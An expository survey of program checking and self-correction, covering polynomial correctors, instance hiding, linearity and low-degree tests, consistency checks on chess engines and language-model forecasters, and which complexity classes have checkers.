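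Yekhanin's *Locally Decodable Codes* compares the two approaches. Plain interpolation works only for error rates below 1/(2(d + 1)), which is 2.4% for d = 20. A corrector that calls P at every point of the line except x tolerates error rates of nearly 1/4 if the field is much larger than d. With d = 20 and a field of 211 elements, for example, each line has 210 usable points, and decoding succeeds if fewer than 45% of the outputs are wrong. If P's error rate is δ, the average share of wrong outputs on a line is also δ, so at most a fraction δ/0.45 of lines can have 45% or more wrong outputs. That fraction is less than half if δ is below 22.5%.

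The limit is 1/4 because errors may cluster on certain lines. Any one queried point, together with x, determines the whole line, so a line could have far more errors than average. The corrector can avoid this by using a random curve x + tb + t²c, where b and c are random points. Any two points on this curve are independent, so on nearly every curve with many points, the share of wrong outputs is close to the overall share δ. The polynomial along the curve has degree up to 2d instead of d, which a large enough field can accommodate. According to *Learning Polynomials with Queries*, by Goldreich, Rubinfeld and Sudan, Gemmell, Lipton and colleagues reached almost 1/4 in *Self Testing / Correcting for Polynomials and for Approximate Functions* (1991). Peter Gemmell and Madhu Sudan reached almost 1/2 in *Highly resilient correctors for polynomials* (1992).

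*Near-Maximum Circuit Lower Bounds for Exponential Time with Merlin-Arthur Queries* (2026) gives a version of the polynomial corrector that handles an error rate of 1/4 and still returns the right value with certainty if the program P has no errors.

Goldreich and colleagues explain that a more basic problem arises once P is wrong on half of the inputs. If the only information the corrector has about f is that it is a low-degree polynomial, P could agree with one such polynomial on half of the inputs and with another on the other half. P's outputs would not show which one the user wanted. Asadi and colleagues give the example of multiplying a vector by a matrix whose only nonzero entries are in the first row. With arithmetic modulo 2, a program that always outputs the zero vector is right on half of all inputs, whatever the first row is.

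The corrector then needs another source of information. If it can read the entries of M, it can compare two candidates for Mx by finding a position where they differ and computing that entry of Mx from the corresponding row of M. This takes about n operations, while computing all of Mx takes n². But the corrector must first produce a list of candidates that includes the right one. Over small fields, Hirahara and Shimizu proved that an ordinary computer can't correct every such program in less than n² time without additional hints about M and P. Asadi and colleagues' quantum method, whose main idea came from ChatGPT 5.5, doesn't need the hints and takes roughly n^(4/3) steps if P takes about n.

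For matrix multiplication, the target function is known in advance, so the corrector cannot mistake another function for it. The corrector in *Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography* (2026) works even if P gets, on average, only slightly more of the product's entries right than the 1/q expected from random guessing, where q is the number of elements in the field. An earlier method, which added four outputs, needed more than 7/8. However, halving P's advantage over guessing makes the correction take about four times as long.

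### Correcting errors without finding them

None of these correctors produces a list of the inputs on which P is wrong. If one of the four products in a multiplication round is wrong, the sum is usually wrong too, but the faulty call can't be identified from the sum. The Berlekamp–Welch method identifies wrong outputs only on one line, which is a tiny sample of the inputs. There are more than 10^900 matrices of size 20 by 20 over a field with 211 elements, so even a program with a very low error rate may be wrong on more inputs than anyone could list.

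Self-correction works even if an attacker chooses which inputs P gets wrong, as long as P is fixed before the corrector draws its random numbers and the error rate stays low enough. To make the multiplication corrector fail on one chosen product, however many rounds it runs, the attacker would have to make P wrong on at least an eighth of all pairs. Errors that common are much easier to detect than one wrong answer among billions. A backdoor normally causes a small set of errors that is very hard to find, so a method that can correct them without finding them is attractive.

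### Hiding the input from the machine

The distribution of each call doesn't depend on x, so a single call reveals nothing about x except its length. A user can therefore get help from a powerful machine without revealing the question. Martín Abadi, Joan Feigenbaum and Joe Kilian posed this problem, called instance hiding, in *On Hiding Information from an Oracle*.

For some functions, one call is enough. Beaver and colleagues give the example of the discrete logarithm, the exponent k for which α^k = x modulo a prime p. Suppose p = 11, α = 2, and the user wants the logarithm of 9. The user picks a random exponent, say 7, multiplies 9 by 2^7, and sends the machine the result, which is 8 modulo 11. The machine's operator sees only this random number. The machine returns 3, because 2^3 = 8. The user subtracts 7 from 3, modulo 10, and gets 6. This is correct because 2^6 = 64, which is 9 modulo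 11.

Multiplication takes more care because anyone who sees both x1 and x2 can add them and get x. Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues point out in *The Power of Adaptiveness and Additional Queries in Random-Self-Reductions* that two calls together may reveal the input even though each one alone reveals nothing. The user therefore has to send the calls to separate machines whose operators don't share what they see.

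This is also why a program with memory can defeat the corrector. After receiving 81 and 56 in the same session, it could infer that the user wants a product involving 37 and return wrong outputs in every round. A program without memory must answer each call with no information about which x it came from.

A line doesn't hide x if two operators cooperate, because two points and their values of t determine x. Beaver and colleagues replaced the line with a random curve of degree m, which hides x from any m cooperating operators. By interpolation, exactly one such curve passes through any given x and any m points those operators might see, so the m points are equally likely whatever x is. The polynomial along the curve has degree up to dm, so the user needs dm + 1 machines. Hiding a 20-by-20 matrix takes 21 machines if no operators cooperate, and 61 if up to three might.

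Feigenbaum and Fortnow recount that Donald Beaver and Feigenbaum first developed the construction behind the polynomial corrector to hide inputs, a technique called instance hiding, and that Lipton later restated it in terms of polynomials and used it to test programs.

A user with several machines can hide the input to any yes-or-no function of n bits, but the same method can't correct a program that handles only bits. The user rewrites the function as a polynomial that has the same values on zeros and ones. For example, "x1 or x2" becomes x1 + x2 − x1x2. This polynomial has degree at most n, so n + 1 machines are enough. But the machines then have to compute the polynomial at arbitrary points of the field, which a program that handles only bits can't do. Computing it there may also be far harder than computing the original function on bits.

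A single machine is much more limited. *Encrypted Queries to Multiple Oracles* (1990) summarizes Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian's main result that a user with ordinary computing power can't get the value of an NP-hard function from one machine while hiding everything about the input x except its length, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. NP-hard functions include many scheduling and routing problems.

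## How can a program be tested without knowing the right answers?

A self-tester estimates the error rate of a program P from identities satisfied by f, the function P is meant to compute, so it doesn't need a list of right answers. Suppose f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all x and y. The tester can draw x and y at random and check whether P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y). If not, at least one of the three outputs is wrong. The converse, that a program which rarely breaks the identity is right on most inputs, requires a theorem.

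### The linearity test

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's linearity test is easiest to analyse when the program P takes a string of n bits and returns one bit. Addition is modulo 2, and strings add position by position. A function f is linear if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all x and y. Every linear function has a fixed set S of positions and returns 1 if x has an odd number of ones in those positions, and 0 otherwise. There are 2^n such functions, one for each S.

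One round of the test has three steps:

1. Draw x and y at random, independently of each other.
2. Call P on x, y and x + y.
3. Accept if P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y), and reject otherwise.

If P fails a round with probability ε, then P differs from some linear function on at most a fraction ε of inputs. With n = 1,000 there are 2^1,000 possible inputs, but 459 rounds are enough to detect, with 99% probability, any program that differs from every linear function on more than 1% of them.

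*Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) gives a short proof, due to Mihir Bellare and colleagues, that uses Fourier analysis to measure how closely P agrees with each linear function. We write the output 0 as +1 and the output 1 as −1, so that adding bits becomes multiplying signs. In this notation, F(x) is P's output and χ_S(x) is the output of the linear function with set S. The Fourier coefficient F̂(S) is the average of F(x)χ_S(x) over all x. Each product is +1 where P agrees with the linear function and −1 where it doesn't, so F̂(S) is 1 minus twice the share of inputs on which they differ.

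The proof needs two facts about these coefficients:

- F(x) is the sum of F̂(S)χ_S(x) over all sets S.
- The squares of the coefficients add up to 1.

Both facts hold because two different linear functions agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the average of χ_S(x)χ_T(x) is 0 unless S = T.

The product F(x)F(y)F(x + y) is +1 when the test accepts and −1 when it rejects. The acceptance probability is therefore 1/2 plus half the average of this product, as *Stabilizer Testing and Magic Entropy via Quantum Fourier Analysis* (2023) writes it. Now replace each F by its sum. This produces one term for every choice of three sets S, T and U, containing the average of χ_S(x)χ_T(y)χ_U(x + y). Because χ_U is linear, χ_U(x + y) = χ_U(x)χ_U(y), so this average is the average of χ_S(x)χ_U(x) times the average of χ_T(y)χ_U(y). At least one of these is 0 unless S, T and U are all the same set. Only the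 cubes remain:

Pr[accept] = 1/2 + 1/2 · Σ F̂(S)³

If the test rejects with probability ε, the cubes of the coefficients add up to 1 − 2ε. Let m be the largest coefficient. Each cube is at most m times the corresponding square, and the squares add up to 1, so m is at least 1 − 2ε. The linear function with that coefficient differs from P on a fraction (1 − m)/2 of inputs, which is at most ε.

For example, let P return 1 only when both of its two input bits are 1:

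| Linear function | Share of inputs where P differs | Coefficient | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| x1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| x2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| x1 + x2 | 3/4 | −1/2 | −1/8 |

The cubes add up to 1/4, so the test accepts with probability 5/8, or for 10 of the 16 possible pairs (x, y). P therefore fails 3/8 of rounds. Its distance from the nearest linear function is 1/4, which is within the theorem's limit.

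Conversely, a program that differs from a linear function on a share δ of inputs fails at most 3δ of rounds, because x, y and x + y are each random. When the failure rate is small, it therefore determines the distance to within a factor of three.

The test assumes that x + y is a valid input to P whenever x and y are. This isn't true of a program that takes only strings with equally many zeros and ones. *Low Soundness Linearity Testing on the Half-Slice* (2026) adapts the test to such programs. The simplest version of the adapted test calls P five times per round instead of three.

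Arithmetic modulo larger numbers needs a different proof, which Don Coppersmith found. *Approximate Testing with Error Relative to Input Size*, by Kiwi, Magniez and Santha, outlines it. For each u, let g(u) be the most common value of P(u + v) − P(v) over all v, which is the value a self-corrector would return. If P fails few enough rounds, nearly all of these values equal g(u), g is linear, and g equals P on most inputs.

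The limit on how many rounds P may fail matters because the simple bound for bit strings doesn't hold in general. Suppose P works modulo 9 and rounds its input to the nearest multiple of 3. The identity P(x + y) = P(x) + P(y) then fails only when x and y are both one more than a multiple of 3 or both one less, which happens in 2/9 of rounds. But P agrees with each linear function on at most three of the nine inputs.

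### Linear but wrong

Passing the linearity test shows that P is close to some linear function, which may not be f. For example, f(x, y) = xy mod R is linear in x when y is fixed. A program that always returns 0 passes every round of the test, and so does one that returns twice the right answer, though both are wrong on nearly every input.

The neighbour test catches them by checking a second identity. Raising x by 1 raises xy by y, so the tester draws z and y at random and checks whether P(z + 1, y) = P(z, y) + y, modulo R. The program that always returns 0 fails unless y is 0, and so does the doubling program, because its output rises by 2y instead of y.

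To see why the two tests together are enough, let D(x) = P(x, y) − xy be P's error for a fixed y. If P satisfies the linearity identity everywhere, D is linear too, so D(0) = 0. If P also satisfies the neighbour identity everywhere, D(z + 1) = D(z) for every z, so D is constant and therefore 0 on every input.

The neighbour test would not work alone. With R = 100, suppose P is right for x below 50 and returns a value 1 too high for x from 50 up. P is then wrong on half of the inputs, but the neighbour identity fails on only 2% of them, at the two places where the error appears and disappears. The same program fails about 62% of linearity rounds. Unlike the neighbour identity, the linearity identity is what Rubinfeld and Madhu Sudan call robust, meaning that a program that rarely breaks it must be close to a function that never does.

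Warmbrand gives the following constants for modular multiplication, where β is the acceptable chance of failure:

| Test | Rounds | Output FAIL if more than this share fails | Rounds for β = 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | 1152 ln(4/β) | 1/144 | 9,555 |
| Neighbour | 32 ln(4/β) | 1/4 | 266 |

He presents the combination as a (1/864, 1/16)-self-tester. A program with an error rate of 1/864 fails at most 3/864, or 1/288, of linearity rounds. That is half the threshold, which leaves room for random variation in the sampling.

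The neighbour threshold is too high for the stated guarantee, because the tester draws a new y in every round. With R = 100, suppose P returns 0 whenever y ends in 7 and the right answer otherwise. P passes every linearity round, since y stays the same within a round. It fails only 10% of neighbour rounds, so the tester outputs PASS, but its error rate is 9.9%, above 1/16. A lower threshold would catch this program, but the tester would need more rounds to estimate a smaller failure rate.

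Ordinary multiplication, without a modulus, doesn't need a neighbour test. The tester draws x1 and x2 below 2^n and adds them to get x, subtracting 2^n if the sum reaches 2^n. When it subtracts, P(x1, y) + P(x2, y) should equal P(x, y) + y·2^n. The tester, like the corrector, computes y·2^n itself. A program that always returns 0 omits this term and one that doubles every answer counts it twice, so each fails about half the rounds.

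These tests also take little enough computation to satisfy Blum's rule. Magniez points out that checking the linearity identity takes only two additions, while computing the function takes a multiplication.

### Low-degree polynomials

Rubinfeld and Sudan extended self-testing to polynomials in *Robust Characterizations of Polynomials with Applications to Program Testing* (1996). Their test uses the same lines as the polynomial corrector, but it also calls P at the starting point and checks whether all the outputs fit one low-degree polynomial.

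For degree d, one round works as follows:

1. Draw a random point x and a random direction h.
2. Call P on the d + 2 points x, x + h, x + 2h, …, x + (d + 1)h.
3. Multiply the outputs by the binomial coefficients of d + 1, with alternating signs, and accept if they add up to 0.

This works because replacing a polynomial g(t) by the difference g(t + 1) − g(t) lowers its degree by one. For the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, the differences are 3, 5, 7, their differences are 2, 2, and the next difference is 0. After d + 1 such steps, a polynomial of degree d becomes zero. The alternating sum combines all the steps into one calculation, which here is −1 + 3·4 − 3·9 + 16 = 0.

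Goldreich (2016), in *Lecture Notes on Low Degree Tests*, proves that these checks are robust when the field's size is a prime above 2d. Every polynomial of degree at most d passes every round. If P differs from every such polynomial on at least a share δ of inputs, it fails each round with probability at least the smaller of δ/2 and a constant divided by d². The number of rounds needed depends on d and δ but not on the number of variables.

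The proof follows Coppersmith's. Each line through x gives a prediction for P(x) from the other d + 1 outputs, and g(x) is the most common prediction. If P rarely fails the test, then g equals P on most inputs, nearly all the lines through each point give the same prediction, and g is a polynomial of degree at most d.

Passing this test also doesn't show which polynomial P is close to. For the permanent of a 20-by-20 matrix, each round takes 22 calls. A program that computes the determinant instead would pass too, because the determinant is also a polynomial of degree 20. To tell them apart, the tester needs another identity that holds for the permanent but not for the determinant.

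### Allowing for rounding errors

Floating-point programs almost never satisfy an identity exactly, so the tester has to accept P(x + y) when it is close to P(x) + P(y). This raises Stanisław Ulam's question of whether a function that always nearly satisfies an identity must be near one that satisfies it exactly. Donald Hyers answered it for linear functions in 1941 by proving that if h(x + y) is always within β of h(x) + h(y), then h is within β of a linear function everywhere.

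h(2x) is within β of 2h(x), so h(2x)/2 is within β/2 of h(x). Doubling x again gives the estimate h(4x)/4, which differs from h(2x)/2 by at most β/4. The next doubling changes the estimate by at most β/8, and so on. The estimates converge to a linear function, and since these bounds add up to β, that function is within β of h.

Funda Ergün, Ravi Kumar and Rubinfeld used this kind of result to build self-testers for a fixed tolerance β. They also replaced the most common value in Coppersmith's proof with the median, because rounding can make all the values slightly different. Kiwi and colleagues give explicit constants. If at most one round in 6,400 misses the tolerance, then P is within 34β of some linear function on at least 99% of the inputs in a range one-eighth as wide as the one on which the tester calls P.

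A fixed tolerance doesn't suit programs whose errors grow with their inputs. A tolerance small enough to catch bad programs on small inputs will fail good programs on large ones. Kiwi and colleagues therefore let the tolerance for an input x grow like |x|^p, for any p below 1.

But floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits, so their errors are roughly proportional to the value, and p = 1. The plain identity f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) no longer works as a test in this case. Magniez gives the example f(x) = θx·log2(|x| + 1), where f(x + y) differs from f(x) + f(y) by at most 2θ times the larger of |x| and |y|. Yet f(x)/x grows without limit, so f is not close to any linear function over a large range.

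His solution is to scale small inputs up to a standard size. The tester multiplies x by a suitable power of two, 2^k, and compares P(2^k·x + y) with 2^k·P(x) + P(y), using a tolerance set by θ. If P fails a fraction δ of rounds, with δ below 1/512, then P is within 137θ|x| of a linear function on all but a fraction 32δ of inputs. Because of the factor of 137, the guaranteed accuracy is about two decimal digits lower than the accuracy tested.

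### Testing models without labels

Machine learning researchers usually measure a model's error rate by running it on labelled examples and counting the mistakes. With 1,000 random examples, the measured rate is within about 4 percentage points of the true rate with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. This works for any task, and the examples can come from the inputs that users send. Self-testing is worth the effort when nobody can supply the labels.

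In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for contradictory answers in three tasks where the right answer is hard to know: evaluating chess positions, forecasting events and making legal decisions. When answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. They describe this as a form of metamorphic testing, a software engineering method that checks relations between several runs of a program.

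Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human, rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a board has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting it shouldn't change the rating. Across 200,000 random positions, the rating changed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. A search that evolved positions to make the ratings differ found up to nine times as many of the large differences as random sampling did.

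The language models of the time did much worse at forecasting. Fluri and colleagues scored each contradiction from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2:

| Check | Requirement | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite have probabilities that add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Forecasts of records and running totals move only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
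| Bayes' rule | P(A given B)·P(B) = P(B given A)·P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

In the legal task, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. For 78 of them, it denied bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

Newer models still contradict themselves. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models 350 families of logic questions, each with several equivalent or related versions. GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86.6% of families, but on only half of those with nested negations. The measured rate of contradiction depends on how the tester obtains the answers. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested whether Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to 1. The sum was off by more than 0.1 in 66.5% of pairs when the researchers read the probabilities from the model's first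 output token, and in 11.9% when the model stated them in words.

Contradictions set a lower limit on the error rate for any task. If a model's yes-or-no answers to a question and its negation conflict in 10% of pairs, at least 5% of the answers are wrong. Setting an upper limit requires a theorem like the one for linear functions, and nobody has proved one for forecasts or bail decisions.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) defines ten checks for forecasts. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything, like a program that always returns 0, passes seven of them, including negation and paraphrase. It fails a check on conditional probabilities. If A has a 50% chance, and B has a 50% chance given A, then the chance of both is 25%, but the forecaster answers 50%. A forecaster whose answers are consistent with each other but wrong could still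 pass all ten checks.

No theorem supports these checks, so the evidence for them has to come from measured correlations. Paleka and colleagues compared consistency with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. Across the models they tested, violations of the conditional check had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. They caution that they tested few forecasters, and that better models may simply be better at both consistency and forecasting.

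Consistency becomes weaker evidence of accuracy once someone optimises for it. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, took forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search and replaced each related group with the nearest consistent set of probabilities. This removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Having a language model reconcile the forecasts also removed every violation, but made the Brier score 4% worse. Their own method, which trains a small model to read the reasoning behind each forecast, improved the score by 9.3%. Without access to that reasoning it improved the score by only 2.7%, so most of the gain came from information that the consistency rules don't contain.

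Consistent errors are also common. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions with known answers, asking each question in several versions. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 60% scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for consistency, a common cutoff for treating an answer as reliable. For 78% of these, the model gave the same wrong answer every time. Keeping only the consistent answers reduced the error rate by about a third. Comparing the two models didn't solve the problem, because they shared 3.5 times as many consistent errors as they would have if their mistakes were independent. Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring the share of consistent but wrong answers on a small labelled sample before relying on consistency in a new field.

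## Which functions can be checked or corrected, and which cannot?

Whether a function has a checker or a self-corrector depends on its structure and little on how hard it is to compute. Researchers have found both tools for several functions that nobody can compute quickly. They have found neither for satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Counting those assignments is at least as hard, because anyone who knows the count also knows whether one exists, yet counting has both tools.

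### Functions with a self-corrector

Most of the correctors described so far rely on one of two identities. Group homomorphisms, such as taking remainders or multiplying by a fixed matrix, satisfy f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for some form of addition. Low-degree polynomials over a finite field, such as the permanent, become polynomials in one variable along every line.

Matrix inversion is neither, but the user can still randomize it with one call to P. To invert A, the user draws a random invertible matrix R and calls P on AR, which is equally likely to be any invertible matrix, whatever A is. If the output is right, multiplying R by it gives R(AR)⁻¹ = RR⁻¹A⁻¹ = A⁻¹. But the user has to multiply matrices, which takes about as long as inverting them. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld therefore let their tools call a library of programs for related matrix functions. *A (de)constructive approach to program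 checking* gave checkers, testers and correctors for inversion, the determinant and the rank that have constant circuit depth and need no library.

The discrete logarithm has an even stronger corrector. The user multiplies x by α^r for a random r, calls P on the product, and subtracts r from the output, as in the example of hiding an input. The user can test a proposed logarithm k by checking that α^k = x, so one correct output is enough, without a majority vote. If P is right on 1% of inputs, trying about 1,400 random values of r will find the logarithm with a chance of failure below one in a million.

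*Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) lists other problems that are as hard on average as in the worst case, including recognizing squares modulo a product of primes and certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For lattices, a program that solves one problem on random inputs yields a method for solving a different problem on every input. This is useful in cryptography, but it isn't self-correction because the two problems are different.

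### A hard function that is still correctable

The determinant of a matrix has the same formula as the permanent, except that half of the products get a minus sign. Gaussian elimination computes the determinant quickly, but Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that the permanent is #P-complete, even for matrices of zeros and ones. #P is the class of functions that count solutions, such as the number of assignments that satisfy a formula. A function in #P is #P-complete if every other function in #P can be quickly translated into it.

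Valiant also conjectured that no small arithmetic circuit computes the permanent. An arithmetic circuit starts from variables and constants, uses only addition and multiplication, and can reuse intermediate results. Lance Fortnow's blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains the two classes involved. VP contains the families of moderate-degree polynomials that have polynomial-size circuits. VNP contains sums of exponentially many values of such polynomials, and the permanent is one of these sums.

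On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released another later that day. Anthropic's proof shows that a circuit for the n-by-n permanent needs at least about exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some constant c > 0, and OpenAI's gives a bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3 (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Both bounds grow faster than any polynomial, but much more slowly than the roughly 2^n operations the best known method takes.

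These bounds for the permanent hold over every field whose characteristic isn't 2. A field's characteristic is the number of 1s that must be added together to get 0, or zero if no number of 1s is enough. Arithmetic modulo 11, for example, has characteristic 11. In characteristic 2, −1 equals 1, so the permanent is the same as the determinant and is easy to compute. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's paper proves the same kind of bound for another polynomial, the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial, over every field, so VP and VNP still differ in characteristic 2.

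Lipton's corrector for the permanent needs a finite field with more than n + 1 elements, and such fields exist in every characteristic except zero. The permanent is therefore provably hard for arithmetic circuits and correctable over the same fields. The corrector depends only on the polynomial's degree, so it makes as many calls for a determinant as for a permanent of the same size, although the determinant is easy to compute and the permanent is hard. Aaronson notes that writing the permanent as the determinant of a larger matrix, with entries that are linear expressions in the original ones, requires a matrix whose size grows faster than any polynomial.

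The theorem, like the lower bound for matrix multiplication, doesn't cover programs that manipulate bits. According to *Computational Complexity*, arithmetic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones. Nobody has proved that ordinary programs need more than polynomial time to compute the permanent.

### What a checker has to prove

For problems without a known fast algorithm, researchers usually require only that the checker's own work be polynomial in the input length. Blum and Kannan used interactive proofs to characterize exactly which functions have such checkers. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power sends random challenges to an untrusted prover, then accepts or rejects the prover's claim.

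*The Complexity of Decision versus Search* (Bellare and Goldwasser, 1994) describes Blum and Kannan's version of interactive proofs, in which an honest prover must be able to convince the verifier using only polynomial time and access to the values of f. A dishonest prover may send any replies, but it has no memory, so each reply can depend only on the current message. A function has a checker exactly when its values have proofs of this kind. For a yes-or-no function, both the "yes" and "no" answers need them.

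A verifier can turn a checker into a proof by running the checker and sending its calls to the prover. An honest prover answers with values of f, and the checker accepts. A dishonest prover without memory behaves like a fixed program, so if the claimed value is wrong, the checker will very probably output BUGGY.

A checker built from a proof runs both the verifier and the honest prover's procedure, calling P whenever that procedure needs a value of f. If P is correct on every input, the verifier accepts. If P(x) is wrong, P and the procedure together act as a memoryless prover making a false claim, which the verifier will very probably reject.

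So designing a checker for f means finding a proof that a prover can give without computing anything harder than f.

### Checking a count

Counting problems have such a proof, called the sum-check protocol. Suppose a prover claims that a formula has K satisfying assignments. The verifier rewrites the formula as a polynomial p that equals 1 on satisfying assignments and 0 on all others, so K should be the sum of p over all inputs of zeros and ones. That sum can have exponentially many terms. The protocol removes one variable at a time:

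1. The prover sends a polynomial g(t), which should be the sum of p with the first variable set to t and the others running over all zeros and ones.
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = K and rejects if it doesn't.
3. The verifier draws a random field element r, fixes the first variable at r, and repeats the process on the remaining variables with g(r) as the new claimed sum.
4. When every variable has a random value, the verifier evaluates p at that point and compares the result with the last claim.

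For example, the formula "x1 or x2" has the polynomial p = x1 + x2 − x1x2 and three satisfying assignments. Suppose arithmetic is modulo 11 and a dishonest prover claims that the formula has no satisfying assignments. The true first polynomial is p(t, 0) + p(t, 1) = t + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. To pass the check in step 2, the prover has to send a different polynomial, such as 2t − 1, whose values add up to 0. The two polynomials agree only at t = 2. If the verifier draws r = 5, the prover must then show that p(5, 0) + p(5, 1) is 9, when it is actually 6.

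The true polynomial in the next round is p(5, t) = 5 − 4t. Its values at t = 0 and t = 1 add up to 6, so the prover must again send a different polynomial, which can agree with the true one for at most one value of t. The verifier draws t at random and computes p(5, t) directly. Across the two rounds, the verifier accepts the false claim with probability at most 2/11. In general the limit is nd/q for n variables, degree d in each variable and a field of q elements. With 100 variables, degree 10 and a field of about 2^61 elements, this is below one in 10^15.

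The verifier never computes the exponentially long sum, but an honest prover must compute each partial sum g. Computing these partial sums is itself a counting problem, so a program for any #P-complete function can supply them. Every #P-complete function, including the permanent, therefore has a checker. The argument also works if P has memory, because P receives each random number only after committing to the polynomial that the number is used to test.

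### Larger classes

PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. It includes deciding who wins many board games when both sides play perfectly. Adi Shamir extended the sum-check method to PSPACE, and Bellare and Goldwasser note that a prover with polynomial memory is enough. PSPACE-complete functions therefore have checkers too.

EXP contains the problems that can be solved in exponential time. László Babai, Fortnow and Carsten Lund showed that two or more provers who can't communicate during the protocol can prove the answers to these problems, using only exponential time themselves. A program without memory can play all the provers, because it can't use the questions put to one when answering for another. EXP-complete functions therefore also have checkers.

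Unless EXP equals PSPACE, a polynomial-time checker for an EXP-complete function works only if the program cannot remember earlier calls. A checker that worked against programs with memory would be an interactive proof with one prover, and only problems in PSPACE have such proofs.

Several separate provers can establish exactly the problems in NEXP, the class whose "yes" answers have certificates of at most exponential length. Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that he, Babai and Lund proved this a year after his 1989 thesis. Because a checker has to prove both answers, every checkable yes-or-no function must have certificates of that length for "no" as well as "yes".

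Some complete functions for PSPACE and EXP also have self-correctors. Any function f on strings of n bits extends to a polynomial of degree at most n over a finite field, as in the method for hiding inputs, and the corrector for polynomials works on this extension. The extension's value at a point z is the sum, over all bit strings b, of f(b) times a weight, which is the product over all positions i of z_i if b_i = 1 and 1 − z_i if b_i = 0. The sum has 2^n terms, but an exponential-time program has time to add them, and a program with polynomial memory can keep a running total, so the extended function stays in the same class as f. Other complete functions in the class may not be correctable, because translating one problem into another can turn random inputs into very unusual ones.

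### Checkers for parallel computation

All these checkers are for problems too hard to solve directly. *A (de)constructive approach to program checking* covers a broad range of easier problems, classified by how quickly many processors can solve them together. RNC^i contains the problems that a polynomial number of processors, making random choices, can solve in about (log n)^i steps on an input of size n. For every i ≥ 1, a problem in RNC^i has a checker in RNC^(i−1), provided that simple parallel computations can be translated into the problem. When i = 2 and n is about a million, the checker takes about 20 steps, while solving the problem takes about 400, ignoring constant factors.

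The hardness condition lets the checker translate part of its own work into inputs for P and verify P's outputs with a simpler checker. Applications include deciding whether a network is connected, whether its vertices can all be paired up along its edges, and whether two networks with few edges at each vertex have the same shape. These were the first checkers for a wide class of functions defined only by computing resources, whereas earlier checkers started from a particular identity or symmetry of f. Under a similar condition, the same approach also gives testers and correctors.

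Some functions have no checker. Andrew Yao constructed the first example, which takes an enormous amount of memory to compute. Bellare and Goldwasser constructed one in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates. Their proof assumes that guessing certificates gives an advantage over random choices in double-exponential time. Earlier work relied on a stronger assumption, that the advantage exists in triple-exponential time. But Bellare and Goldwasser built their function for the proof, so its existence doesn't settle whether familiar problems in NP have checkers.

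### Why satisfiability is hard to check

Satisfiability is NP-complete, so every problem in NP can be translated into it. A checker can confirm a "yes" from the program P by using P to find a satisfying assignment. It sets the first variable to true and calls P on the simplified formula. If P outputs "yes", the checker keeps that value. Otherwise, it sets the variable to false, and it repeats the process for each remaining variable. A formula with 100 variables takes at most 100 further calls. The checker then substitutes the values into the original formula and accepts the "yes" only if they satisfy it, so it never accepts a false "yes".

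A "no" means that none of the 2^n assignments satisfies the formula, and nobody knows how to prove this with only the power to decide satisfiability. The graph isomorphism checker tests a "no" by randomly relabelling one of two graphs, but no similar method is known for formulas. The sum-check protocol can prove that the number of satisfying assignments is zero, and *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) presents it as the way to verify such statements. But the honest prover then has to count satisfying assignments, and a program that decides satisfiability outputs only "yes" or "no".

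Counting satisfying assignments appears to be much harder than deciding whether one exists. The polynomial hierarchy extends NP with alternating conditions, such as "there is a choice for which every reply has an answer", and each additional alternation gives a new level. Seinosuke Toda proved that every problem in the hierarchy reduces to counting. If a polynomial-time procedure could count satisfying assignments by calling a satisfiability program, the whole hierarchy would reduce to satisfiability and collapse to a low level. Most complexity theorists think the hierarchy does not collapse. A checker for satisfiability therefore probably needs a new protocol that avoids exact counting, and nobody has found one or proved that none exists.

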